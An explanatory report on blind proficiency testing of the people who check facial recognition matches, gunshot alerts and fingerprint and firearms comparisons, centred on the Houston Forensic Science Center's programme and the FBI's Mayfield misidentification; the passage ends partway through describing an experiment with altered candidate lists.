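# Blind proficiency testing of the people who review facial recognition matches, gunshot alerts and other algorithmic output in policing

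## What human reviewers do and how a proficiency test measures them

Police departments use software to search databases of faces and fingerprints, and to detect possible gunshots in city noise. A human reviewer usually accepts or rejects the software's output before anyone acts on it. Some reviewers are examiners, who have full forensic training and the standing to report conclusions to a court. Others are police investigators trained on one system, or employees of the company that sells it. A proficiency test measures how often a reviewer is right, using items whose true answer (the ground truth) the tester already knows. In a blind proficiency test, these items arrive as ordinary work, so the reviewer does not know they are a test.

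### From a photograph to a lead

New York's police have used facial recognition since 2011. The NYPD's public policy on the technology, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes the steps. A detective who has a picture of an unknown person sends it with a case number to a facial recognition investigator. The investigator checks that the purpose is authorised, chooses the image to search with (the probe image), and may crop, rotate or brighten it. Software then compares the probe image with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs and returns a candidate list of possible matches.

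The investigator is the first person to judge whether two photographs show the same person, comparing each candidate with the probe by eye on features such as ears, nose, hairline, scars and tattoos. If one candidate remains, other facial recognition investigators review the choice, the detective runs a background check, and a supervisor decides whether to give final approval. An approved candidate goes into the case file as an investigative lead, with a notice that the match alone is not probable cause for an arrest. The peer reviewers see only what the first investigator puts forward, so they can catch a wrong acceptance much more easily than a wrong rejection.

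British police work in a similar way when they search after an incident. According to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software lists the most similar images from a national database of over 16.5 million facial records, and an operator verifies any match before passing it on. Forces ran 252,798 of these searches in 2024.

### From a bang to a patrol car

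Reviewers of gunshot alerts have far less time. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses acoustic sensors spread across a neighbourhood. According to the City of San Francisco (2021), each sensor records the time and audio of any sudden, impulsive sound, the system combines readings from several sensors to locate it, and software classifies the event as a potential gunshot. A reviewer at the company's Incident Review Center then receives the recording.

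A SoundThinking reviewer confirms or changes the machine's label for a sound, and the company designs the review to take under 60 seconds, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. If the reviewer decides the sound was gunfire, the police receive an alert with the number of shots and any sign of several shooters or an automatic weapon. The alert goes to the local precinct and then to officers' phones. In June 2023 the average response took 3 minutes 50 seconds. SoundThinking's web page *Leading Gunshot Detection System* describes the reviewers' job as making sure that the events "are indeed gunfire". Rejecting sounds is at least as much a part of the job, since the Comptroller's auditors found that most of the sounds the sensors pick up are dismissed.

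### Why a score for the software is not enough

The NYPD cites evaluations of facial recognition software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, to support its use of the technology. It says its investigators are trained, but training does not measure their accuracy. A good score for the software also does not establish how accurate decisions are when investigators and software are combined.

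Reviewers can get very different results from software with the same accuracy score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software puts the right person on the candidate list in 90 of every 100 searches where the gallery contains that person. A reviewer who then picks the right face nine times in ten produces 81 correct leads, and one who does so six times in ten produces 54. In another 100 searches, the gallery does not contain the person. Unless the system applies a threshold (a minimum similarity score), it still returns the closest faces, all of them wrong. A reviewer who accepts a face in 5 of these searches creates 5 false leads, while a less careful one might create 30.

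Testing the reviewer separately on random pairs of faces and multiplying the two results would not help much, because the software selects for resemblance and the wrong candidates a reviewer sees are mostly lookalikes. The reviewer may also be swayed by automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine when one's own judgement would have differed. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for legislators, lists this bias among the reasons a human check can make results worse, along with people's weakness at matching unfamiliar faces and at recognising faces of other races. The brief draws here on general research into people and machines and does not measure police reviewers.

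The same brief distinguishes three levels of testing. Technology testing, which NIST does, covers only the algorithm. Scenario testing simulates a real use with volunteers and staged images. Operational testing covers the system as an agency runs it, with the agency's own images, gallery, settings and reviewers. The Policing Project wants every agency that uses the technology to undergo operational testing, though it concedes that no standard protocol exists.

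### Four kinds of test

People outside forensic science, and some inside it, use "tested" for at least four different things.

A validation study tests whether a method works at all. For methods that rely on human judgement, this means a "black-box" study, in which many examiners each decide many items with known answers and researchers count the errors. In a 2016 report to the White House on forensic evidence, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists, found only one properly designed black-box study of matching bullets and cartridge cases to guns. The rate of false matches in that study was estimated at 1 in 66, and possibly as high as 1 in 46. This rate is for the examiners as a group and doesn't measure any individual examiner's accuracy.

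A competence test determines whether a person may start working independently, and proficiency tests then check repeatedly how well they are doing. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences, mainly divides proficiency tests into open tests, in which the examiner knows that the sample is a test, and blind tests, in which the examiner believes it is a real case.

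Nearly all the tests that laboratories buy are open, and the fingerprint ones are easy. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, describe a typical one from Collaborative Testing Services, the leading US supplier. Between 300 and 500 participants receive eleven or twelve crime-scene prints and decide which of four known people, if any, left each one. Most participants score 100%. PCAST quotes the company's president, who told a federal commission in 2015 that "Easy tests are favored by the community." Non-examiners can also enter, and their answers usually look no different from the experts'. The results also don't show whether one person answered or a whole office conferred. A perfect score on such a test rules out gross incompetence but shows little else about an examiner's ability.

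A blind test fails if examiners recognize it, so the tester has to imitate real casework. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020), in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, count this realism among its chief merits. A blind item also goes through every stage from submission to report, while an open test may cover only the comparison. Blind testing is one of the few ways to catch deliberate misconduct, because examiners are unlikely to commit it when they know they are being tested.

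A record of past cases cannot replace any of these. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, reasoning that the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST objected, this assumes that every error had been discovered.

### Two meanings of "blind"

"Blind" also has an older, looser use in forensic work, for keeping information from the person who makes a comparison. A laboratory may hide case details that are irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's confession, a practice forensic scientists call context management. It may also ask a second examiner to repeat the work without learning the first one's conclusion. Mejia and colleagues call this blind verification and point out that, because nobody knows the true answer, it measures whether the two examiners agree but cannot show whether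 either is right.

A reviewer can be blind to the case details but know they are being tested, or can receive a full and misleading case story without knowing that the item is a test. In practice, the two kinds of blinding help each other. The National Commission on Forensic Science, in a paper published by the US Department of Justice, noted that once a laboratory controls what its examiners learn about a case, it can insert research samples without their noticing far more easily. This is because the tester has fewer case details to fake.

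Hiding the test matters because people may work differently when they know that someone is checking, a pattern called the Hawthorne effect. The best direct comparisons come from chemistry. Mejia and colleagues describe two studies from the 1970s, covering 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories, in which the laboratories missed more drugs in blind samples than in declared ones. False detections were also more common in blind samples in the first study, but less common in the second. A 2001 paper comparing blind and declared tests at two large state laboratories that measured lead in blood also found higher error rates under blind conditions, and suggested that staff may have taken special care with samples they knew were tests.

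There is less evidence on comparison by eye. Research has found that examiners spend extra time on proficiency tests, and a survey of fingerprint examiners supports this. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), a paper on a blind programme for firearms examiners, adds that open tests differ from casework in their packaging, paperwork and the way they reach the analyst, and that this may inflate accuracy. An open test score therefore probably overstates how accurate an examiner is in casework. The drug and lead results can't be used to estimate the size of that effect for people who match faces or listen to recordings of possible gunshots.

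### Scoring a set of answers

Suppose a reviewer looks at 20 pairs of face photographs. Ten pairs are same-source items, where both photographs show the same person, and ten are different-source items, where they show different people. The reviewer rates each pair from 1 (certainly different people) to 5 (certainly the same person). Ratings of 4 and 5 count as acceptances, 1 and 2 count as rejections, and 3 counts as inconclusive, which is a permitted answer.

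| Rating | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (inconclusive) | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The false positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that the reviewer wrongly accepts, here 1 of 10, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of same-source pairs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, here 2 of 10, or 20%. For gunshots, the false positive rate is the share of other sounds that the reviewer accepts as gunfire, and the false negative rate is the share of real shots that the reviewer rejects.

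The five inconclusive answers can change both figures. If the scorer drops them from the count, the false positive rate becomes 1 in 6 (17%) and the false negative rate 2 in 9 (22%). If the scorer counts them as mistakes, on the view that a good reviewer should have reached an answer, the rates rise to 50% and 30%. Researchers face the same choice in real studies. The FBI's 2011 study of 169 fingerprint examiners gave a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 7.5%, but Luby and colleagues note that both figures exclude the inconclusive answers, which made up 4,907 of 17,121 responses. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every hard item would score very well under that rule.

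Error rates can also mislead when the denominator is unclear. London's Metropolitan Police scans passing faces against a watchlist, and in 2024–25 its system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct. The ten wrong ones are about 0.5% of alerts. The UK Parliament POST briefing gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which makes sense only as a share of all faces scanned, implying about 3.3 million scans. Both rates are correct, but the first is more relevant to a person officers have just stopped.

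A score that leaves out one kind of error can reward bad reviewing. New York's contract for ShotSpotter divides the number of alerts sent by that number plus the number of shootings the system missed or mislabelled. The New York City Comptroller's figures for Manhattan in June 2022 give a score of 133 out of 154, or 86%, below the 90% target. If the reviewers had also labelled 100 firecrackers as gunfire, the score would have risen to 233 out of 254, or 92%.

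Two further measures each combine both kinds of item in one number. The area under the curve, or AUC, uses the whole range of ratings. Each same-source item is paired with each different-source item, which makes 100 pairings in this example. A pairing scores one point if the same-source item has the higher rating and half a point if the ratings tie. The five same-source items rated 5 are rated higher than all ten different-source items, which gives 50 points. The two rated 4 add 19 points between them, and the remaining three add 7, 4 and 1.5. The total is 81.5 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The curve plots the share of same-source items accepted against the share of different-source items accepted at every possible cut-off from strict to lax, and the area beneath it is also 0.815.

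The other measure, d-prime, needs only the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of same-source items accepted) − z(share of different-source items accepted)

The z function converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. The reviewer accepted 7 of 10 same-source pairs (z = 0.524) and 1 of 10 different-source pairs (z = −1.282), so d-prime is 1.81. Guessing gives a d-prime of 0. This calculation counts inconclusive answers as non-acceptances; excluding them gives 1.73. A reviewer with no false positives, a common outcome in a short test, has no finite d-prime, and scorers usually correct for this by adding half an acceptance and one item to each group.

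D-prime measures a reviewer's skill separately from their readiness to say yes. Suppose one reviewer accepts 84% of same-source pairs and 50% of different-source pairs, and another accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a d-prime of about 1, but the first would wrongly accept three times as many innocent people. Neither d-prime nor AUC can therefore replace the false positive rate in judging how far a police unit's leads can be trusted.

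None of these figures accounts for how hard the items were. Luby and colleagues reanalysed the FBI data with a Rasch model, used in educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's proficiency and an item's difficulty. Examiners with nearly identical raw scores, between 94% and 96%, differed substantially in estimated proficiency, partly because some had received easier prints.

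### The calls for blind testing

The 2009 report came from a committee that the National Academy of Sciences set up at the request of Congress. Its summary, published under the National Research Council's name, called for routine, mandatory proficiency testing on a realistic cross-section of casework, and for mandatory certification of forensic scientists that would include proficiency testing. The committee discussed blind tests only briefly. It wrote that proficiency testing should include them "in appropriate circumstances" and cited an earlier government estimate that blind DNA tests would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year for a single test per laboratory. Later papers, including *Blind testing in firearms*, credit the report with recommending blind tests as a more precise measure of a worker's accuracy. In the report, that phrase describes the position of ASCLD/LAB, the main US accreditor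 of crime laboratories, which recommended blind tests but did not require them.

In 2016 PCAST went further and wanted laboratories to pursue blind testing "vigorously". It expected wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories. It asked the FBI Laboratory to start routine blind tests in its own casework within four years and to help state and local laboratories do the same. It also wanted a disinterested third party to oversee proficiency tests. Experts who had taken only open tests should, in its view, tell juries that the results probably overstate their accuracy. But PCAST did not call for blind testing to be required, because nobody had yet designed and evaluated the procedures.

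The share of US forensic laboratories reporting blind tests had, however, fallen from more than 20% in 2002 to 10% in 2014, according to Mejia and colleagues. In 2014 it was 39% among federal laboratories and 5 to 8% among state, county and municipal ones. Both reports also dealt with forensic science, and the seven methods that PCAST examined did not include police facial recognition searches or gunshot alerts. The most thorough non-federal programme that Mejia and colleagues knew of began in 2015 at the Houston Forensic Science Center. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the center's staff built the programme on the 2009 recommendations.

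## Houston's blind tests of fingerprint and firearms examiners

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence mainly for the Houston Police Department but has operated independently of it since 2014. A quality division that does no casework runs the blind tests and reports to senior management. The division aims to send each discipline about one blind test for every 20 cases that discipline completes. In 2018 that meant ten fingerprint comparison tests and one firearms test a month.

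### How a mock case enters the queue

In the procedure that Hundl and colleagues describe for fingerprint tests, groups of five staff volunteers touch a clean, smooth surface with varying pressure, sometimes twisting their fingers to distort the print. The local police database, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), holds a full set of each volunteer's prints under an invented name. Quality staff dust the prints on the surface with black powder, lift them with tape and stick them to a police lift card. They add a sketch of where an officer supposedly found the prints.

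The paperwork has to be just as convincing. Staff take a name and birth date from a fake-name website, choose a street address in the city from an online map, and reserve a real case number in the police records system. Police number their cases in sequence, so a number that is too old or too new would reveal the test. The card then goes to the police property room, where it gets a barcode, and on to the laboratory with the real evidence.

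Most other kinds of evidence also need a request from an officer, whose name the examiner can see. Several officers let the quality division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer each time in case an examiner calls with a question about the fictitious case, though few do. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article based largely on interviews with the center's managers, reports that case managers handle most contact between investigators and examiners.

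The fingerprint supervisor usually knows which cases are tests, but for some tests the division tells nobody in the section. An examiner who received two cases that led to the same invented person might recognise the print or its database number. The section had ten comparison examiners in early 2019, so each volunteer's prints could be used in at most ten tests before the division replaced them.

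Firearms tests are harder to make. The firearms section manager makes them with an employee who does no comparisons. They fire guns that the police were going to destroy, guns from the laboratory's reference collection, or privately owned guns. Bullets fired into a water tank come out cleaner than bullets that have hit concrete or a body, so they have also fired into other materials, once into a cow's liver. An ultraviolet pen mark, invisible to the examiner, records which gun fired each item.

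Some of the firearms evidence is deliberately difficult. Four cases used Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, about half of the comparisons involved evidence made with two guns of the same class. These guns share manufactured features, such as the number and twist of the barrel's grooves, so examiners have to rely on fine marks peculiar to each gun.

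### How often examiners spotted a test

The programme began with toxicology and added the other disciplines over almost three years. Hundl and colleagues counted the tests completed by the end of 2018 and the ones that examiners had recognised as tests.

| Discipline | Start | Completed | Spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | September 2015 | 381 | 13 |
| Firearms, blind verification | November 2015 | 40 | Examiners knew |
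| Firearms, blind tests | December 2015 | 25 | 3 |
| Seized drugs | December 2015 | 284 | 31 |
| Forensic biology | October 2016 | 16 | 0 |
| Fingerprints, developing prints on objects | October 2016 | 34 | 3 |
| Fingerprints, comparison | November 2017 | 107 | 1 |
| Digital forensics | November 2017 | 10 | 0 |
| Audio and video | June 2018 | 4 | 0 |

Excluding the blind verifications, examiners recognized 51 of 861 blind tests as tests, or about 6%. The rate was 11% for drugs and about 1% for fingerprint comparison, where a custody record revealed the only detected test by showing that the quality division had handled the item.

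Lab staff recognized the other tests from small details. The handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that their samples had almost identical chemical profiles. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using it would put their hands. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

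The laboratory's chief executive, Peter Stout, has a bet with the staff to encourage them to report the blind tests they spot. An examiner who correctly identifies a test gets a $10 coffee-shop gift card, and one who is wrong owes Stout a dollar. Examiners must explain what gave the test away, and the quality division changes later tests accordingly. The count of 51 is still a minimum, since an examiner may suspect a test and say nothing. Stout had given out only about a dozen cards in the first four years, so the bet doesn't account for all the discoveries.

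### What counts as a pass

All 901 completed cases in the table were rated "satisfactory". A fingerprint examiner's answer is satisfactory if it links the print to the right invented name. An answer of no match is also satisfactory if a manager later confirms that the right name was missing from the computer search's list of candidates. In firearms, an inconclusive answer is satisfactory if the section manager considers it technically sound.

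The quality division scores each case as a whole, so if an examiner gets one of ten cartridge cases wrong, the whole case fails. But the rule doesn't cover every mistake. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on the packaging. They went ahead with the drug analysis, which meant the fingerprint work could no longer be done. The laboratory added a third check for such requests, but the case did not count as unsatisfactory.

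### What the fingerprint tests found

Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, analysed 376 prints from 144 blind cases that Houston's examiners handled over about two and a half years. Most cases had one print, though some had as many as 13. The people who left 302 of the prints (80.3%) were in the database.

An examiner first decides whether a print is fit for a computer search. The Houston examiners judged 92.0% of the prints fit to search, 6.1% good enough only to compare by eye, and 1.6% of no value. After searching, they linked 33.0% of all the prints to the right person and correctly reported no match for 18.1%, for a total of 51.1% correct. They never linked a print to the wrong person, but they reported no match for 41.0% of the prints when the right person was in the database.

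Nearly all of that 41.0% arose in the search, not from examiners overlooking the right person. The percentages imply that the right person was on about 126 candidate lists. Examiners found that person 124 times and reported no match the other two times. Roughly 220 other searches returned only wrong people, and the examiners accepted none of them.

These counts are the closest measure in the Houston data of how well people check an algorithm's candidates. But they reflect the work of two examiners, because a second examiner verifies any proposed match before the name goes to the police as a lead. The study therefore can't show how many wrong matches a lone examiner would have let through.

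The search placed the right person among its top ten results 41.7% of the time, below the 53.4% that researchers expected from the quality of the prints. These figures come from *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, a summary by CSAFE, the forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University that funded the work. A CSAFE news article attributes part of the shortfall to possible limits in how examiners use the system. An open test that skips the search would not have revealed the shortfall.

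Print quality made a large difference. The researchers used FBI software to score the prints from 0 to 100 and called those above 65 "Good", those from 45 to 65 "Bad" and those below 45 "Ugly". CSAFE gives the results for 373 of the prints.

| Quality | Prints | Correct | Missed, with the source in the database | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
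| Ugly | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

A laboratory could raise its score substantially just by making cleaner test prints. Gardner recommends using quality scores to check that blind cases resemble real ones. Houston's set contained few very poor prints, and CSAFE wants future studies to include the full range of images that examiners receive.

### The firearms results and the argument over "inconclusive"

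The firearms study covers 51 blind cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021 by a section with 11 examiners. These cases produced 570 determinations of whether two items came from the same gun or whether an item was fit to compare. The researchers set aside 12 because the true answer was unknown: the ultraviolet marks had rubbed off or nobody had made them. Of the other 558, 386 were same-source comparisons, 143 were different-source comparisons, and 29 concerned fragments and other items that were too poor to compare.

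No examiner matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun, and the laboratory recorded no unsatisfactory results. But 225 comparisons were inconclusive. The paper reports this as 40.3% of the comparisons with a definite true answer, but that percentage is based on a total of 558, which includes the 29 unsuitable items. Without them, it is 42.5%.

The verdict on the examiners depends almost entirely on how these answers count.

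| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Different-source comparisons wrong | Same-source comparisons wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 0 of 143 (0%) | 0 of 386 (0%) |
| Left out | 0 of 37 (0%) | 0 of 267 (0%) |
| Errors | 106 of 143 (74%) | 119 of 386 (31%) |

The paper defends the first treatment. A damaged bullet may not carry enough marks to support any conclusion, and the standards of the examiners' professional association allow "inconclusive" then, which is better than guessing. The laboratory also made some of the evidence poor on purpose, partly because commercial open tests seldom include items whose expected answer is "inconclusive". The section manager later examined the 12 excluded comparisons and couldn't decide them either.

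This defence is fairly convincing for bullets, where 62% of all determinations were inconclusive, but weaker for cartridge cases. Examiners correctly matched 184 of 194 same-source pairs of cartridge cases, so the marks were usually good enough to compare. Yet they ruled out a match for only 24 of the 71 different-source pairs and called the other 47 inconclusive. The intended difficulty of a test case also had no significant effect on the results, though 51 test cases may be too few to detect one.

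The section's rules probably explain part of the gap. An examiner can easily rule out a match when two items differ in class features, such as the number of grooves. When those features agree, the rules allow an elimination only "in some instances", where the finer marks disagree markedly. An examiner may therefore be unable to report an elimination for two guns of the same class, even when they doubt that the items came from the same gun.

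In these tests, examiners ruled out a match in 37 of the 143 comparisons (26%) where the gun had not fired the bullet. They were also about 2.4 times as likely to answer "inconclusive" in these comparisons as in those where the gun had fired the bullet. A jury that treats "inconclusive" as neutral could therefore be ignoring weak evidence in the defendant's favour.

Some of the items really were undecidable, so not all 225 inconclusive answers were errors. But "no unsatisfactory results" is too generous a summary. A laboratory should publish the inconclusive rate separately for same-source and different-source items. Houston's record is good on false matches, the error most likely to convict an innocent person. There were none in 143 comparisons, though the true rate could still be above zero, especially as many comparisons shared a case and some shared an item.

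The scoring also has less independent oversight than PCAST wanted. The manager of the section being tested helps make the evidence, sets the expected results, and judges whether inconclusive answers were justified. A panel from another laboratory could rate whether each item allows a definite conclusion before the examiners see it, which would prevent many arguments about inconclusive answers.

The results show little about any single examiner, because two examiners agreed on every reported conclusion. In 8 of the 40 blind verifications completed by the end of 2018, the two first reached different conclusions and then talked until they agreed. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* argues that blind testing will make it possible to calculate error rates for individual analysts. Mejia and colleagues are more cautious. They write that blind proficiency tests "are not error rates studies", though they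 think pooled results from many laboratories could improve knowledge of errors. Their caution seems right for firearms, where 11 examiners had 51 cases between them, an average of fewer than five each.

### Why other laboratories hesitate

Mejia and colleagues drew their list of obstacles from a 2018 meeting in Pittsburgh with managers from seven laboratory systems. Making test evidence realistic was high on the list. Examiners know which drugs turn up in which neighbourhoods and which officers make only large seizures, so a detail unrelated to the sample can reveal that a case is a test. Houston's staff studied ordinary submissions before they started testing, and learned from each test that an examiner spotted. They now fill in some forms with their non-dominant hand to make the writing messier. The police also give them drugs and guns due for destruction, which look more authentic than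 anything from a supplier.

The managers also worried about cost, because accreditation still requires declared tests and blind tests would be an additional expense. Stout told the meeting that Houston spends about as much on blind tests as on declared ones. This is consistent with figures from Hundl and colleagues, which show that in 2018 the laboratory spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests and $28,000 on commercial declared tests. Nearly all of the $30,000 was for toxicology. Supplies for the fingerprint tests cost $20, and those for the firearms tests cost nothing.

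Those sums leave out staff time. Five people in the quality division shared the work, with one doing most of it. Hundl and colleagues conclude that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Smaller laboratories may not have two people to spare. Participants at the Pittsburgh meeting suggested that laboratories could form a consortium to buy materials and share test evidence.

A laboratory also needs the police to submit its fake cases. This is relatively easy in Houston, where one department sends most of the work and Stout spent a long time persuading its leaders. The Allegheny County laboratory in Pittsburgh, by contrast, serves more than 100 agencies. In some places examiners and officers are friends, and an officer may warn an examiner that a request is special. Mejia and colleagues advise laboratories to choose a police partner that can keep a secret and to route questions through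 case managers, as Houston does.

The fake evidence must then stay out of real investigations. Houston's case software hides the test label from everyone outside the quality division, which keeps track of the reports. Databases are a bigger problem, since a search could link a volunteer or a borrowed gun to an actual crime. For fingerprint tests, Houston invents only burglaries and other non-violent offences, because its examiners search prints from such crimes only in the local database. The sheriff's office removes the invented records after use. Cartridge cases normally go into a national ballistic image database, so quality staff skip that step and package the evidence as if someone had entered it.

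DNA has been the hardest discipline to test blind. The laboratory checks DNA profiles against an internal list of staff and purchased samples to keep test profiles out of CODIS, the national DNA database. This safeguard has failed at least once. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that Houston reported accidentally uploading two blind test profiles to CODIS. The commission accepted the laboratory's corrective measures and took no further action.

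The last obstacle is fear of the results. Practitioners in some forensic disciplines long claimed an error rate of zero, and a court may order a laboratory to hand over its test results. Houston told its examiners about the programme in advance and promised to treat a failed test like any other quality problem. It also held a blind tasting of chocolate chip cookies to put people at ease. Examiners have since said the tests make them more confident as witnesses. Houston publishes its results, but many of the managers in Pittsburgh doubted they could do the same.

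### The programme since 2023

Houston has kept testing at a steady rate. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), a set of papers for its March meeting, reports 350 blind submissions in 2024 and 4,078 blind cases in the programme's first ten years, to September 2025. It also reports that making the evidence took roughly 5,000 hours, which is a little over an hour per case, or about a quarter of one full-time job over the ten years.

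Fingerprint and firearms comparison make up a small part of the blind tests. The papers for the January meeting, also titled *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), include a chart of the 2025 tests. It appears to show 156 submissions in toxicology, 12 in firearms and 9 in fingerprint comparison, along with 41 blind verifications in the last two disciplines. Firearms examiners seem to have completed only one blind test that year, while their backlog of real cases grew. At that pace, the firearms section will take many years to collect enough results to draw firm conclusions about false matches.

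Other laboratories have shown interest, but few had published blind test results by the time of the 2022 firearms paper. In 2018 Houston gave some of its prepared blood samples to several laboratories for toxicology pilot studies. After allegations of data manipulation, staff from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation visited in early 2025 to learn about the programme. In April 2025 the Texas commission adopted a blind verification policy for firearms examination, though blind verification does not replace tests with known answers.

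## Fingerprint examiners checking computer search results

None of Houston's blind fingerprint tests led to a false match, but the FBI made one in 2004 while checking the results of a computer search. On 11 March that year, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators, and the FBI received a digital image of it. A senior FBI examiner searched databases covering more than 47 million people. One of the resulting lists had 20 candidates, and the examiner decided that the print matched the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI had his prints because police had arrested him as a teenager, on a charge that was later dropped.

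The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court wants to secure. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. A judge released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

### Why four examiners agreed

By then, four experienced examiners had attributed the print to Mayfield: the first examiner, his unit chief, a retired FBI examiner who formally verified the match, and a court-appointed expert. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, gives several reasons to doubt that their opinions were independent.

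FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match, but the verifier knew that a colleague had already declared one. Verifiers very rarely refused to confirm a match. The unit chief had not had to settle any disagreements since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General noted that this could mean that first examiners were careful or that verification caught very little. Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences between them. Both said they had too little time for a proper study, and neither had a formal role that allowed them to object.

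The Inspector General did not find compelling evidence that the verification procedure had caused the mistake, partly because the court's expert also agreed with the FBI, though disagreeing would not have meant contradicting a colleague. But the FBI had already announced its identification, so the expert also knew what answer to expect. His agreement can't show whether the prints would have misled someone who didn't know the FBI's conclusion.

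All four were also looking at the same unusual resemblance. FBI examiners later identified Daoud using ten of the features that had pointed to Mayfield. After finding these similarities, the examiners began to reason backwards, interpreting unclear details in the Madrid print as features they could see in Mayfield's. One corner of the Madrid print did not fit his finger at all, which they explained as a second touch, perhaps by someone else.

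The Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". Some members of an expert panel convened by the FBI blamed the error on too much faith in the computer. The Inspector General was not persuaded, because the first examiner had run searches on at least seven other prints from the Madrid investigation without declaring a match.

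One of the Inspector General's recommendations comes close to blind testing. The FBI would mix a small share of non-matching pairs into the work sent for verification, so that a verifier could never assume a colleague had found a match. Someone other than the first examiner would choose these decoys. If the laboratory made them from prints of known origin, it could also count how often verifiers accepted a false match.

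### How a search finds lookalikes

The examiner marks points on the crime-scene print where a ridge ends or splits in two, and an automated fingerprint identification system searches for recorded prints with a similar arrangement. It scores each one and returns the highest-scoring prints in order. The FBI's system returned 10 to 20 candidates, depending on the database. The true match may not have the highest score, so the examiner compares the candidates by eye.

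If the right person is missing from the database, the list contains the strangers whose prints look most similar. A larger database is more likely to contain a confusing lookalike. Suppose, for illustration, that one finger in 100 million resembles a given crime-scene print closely enough to mislead an examiner. A database of 3,000 people holds 30,000 fingers, so the chance that it contains a lookalike is about 0.03%. A database of 47 million people holds 470 million fingers, so it would contain between four and five lookalikes on average, and the chance of at least one is about 99%.

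Examiners call a print that closely resembles one from a different person a close non-match. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) collects earlier experiments showing that such prints can produce error rates far above the 0.1% in the FBI's 2011 study. In one, 158 experts judged five cases with close non-matches and had a false positive rate of 2.2%. In another, 11 of 124 examiners wrongly declared a match on a single pair of prints. Later, 3 of 29 experienced examiners made the same error on that pair, and then so did 15.9% of those who saw it in a mandatory test at 125 Chinese agencies. A new pair in the Chinese test had an error rate of 28.1%.

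These figures come from a few pairs that researchers chose for being deceptive, so they can't be read as error rates for casework. But they show that an average over ordinary pairs can hide a serious weakness. Eldridge and colleagues write that training and proficiency tests rarely include close non-matches, largely because they take so long to find. To find some, they collected about 5,500 marks from roughly 100 volunteers and had police laboratories in several countries search for the closest wrong candidates. The researchers know who left each mark, so they know the right answer for each pair.

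In a trial of some of these pairs, 40 to 47 examiners judged each one, and very few accepted a wrong match. But the examiners knew the study was about close non-matches. Eldridge and colleagues suspect this made them more cautious, which may have reduced errors.

### Altered lists in ordinary work

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues placed altered candidate lists in examiners' normal work to test whether a candidate's position on the list affects the examiner's decision. Dror and Wertheim's longer report to the US government, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), gives the details and covers three experiments.

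The first experiment involved 23 examiners, all qualified to testify in court. Each received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. This came to 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The researchers drew the non-matching candidates from a database of just over 3,000 people. They put the true match in about half of the lists, where it came first, second or third, well down the list, or last. Different examiners received the same crime-scene print with its match in different places, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from that of the print's difficulty.

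The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match. The FBI had no such rule in the Mayfield case, and the first examiner stopped once he had settled on Mayfield.

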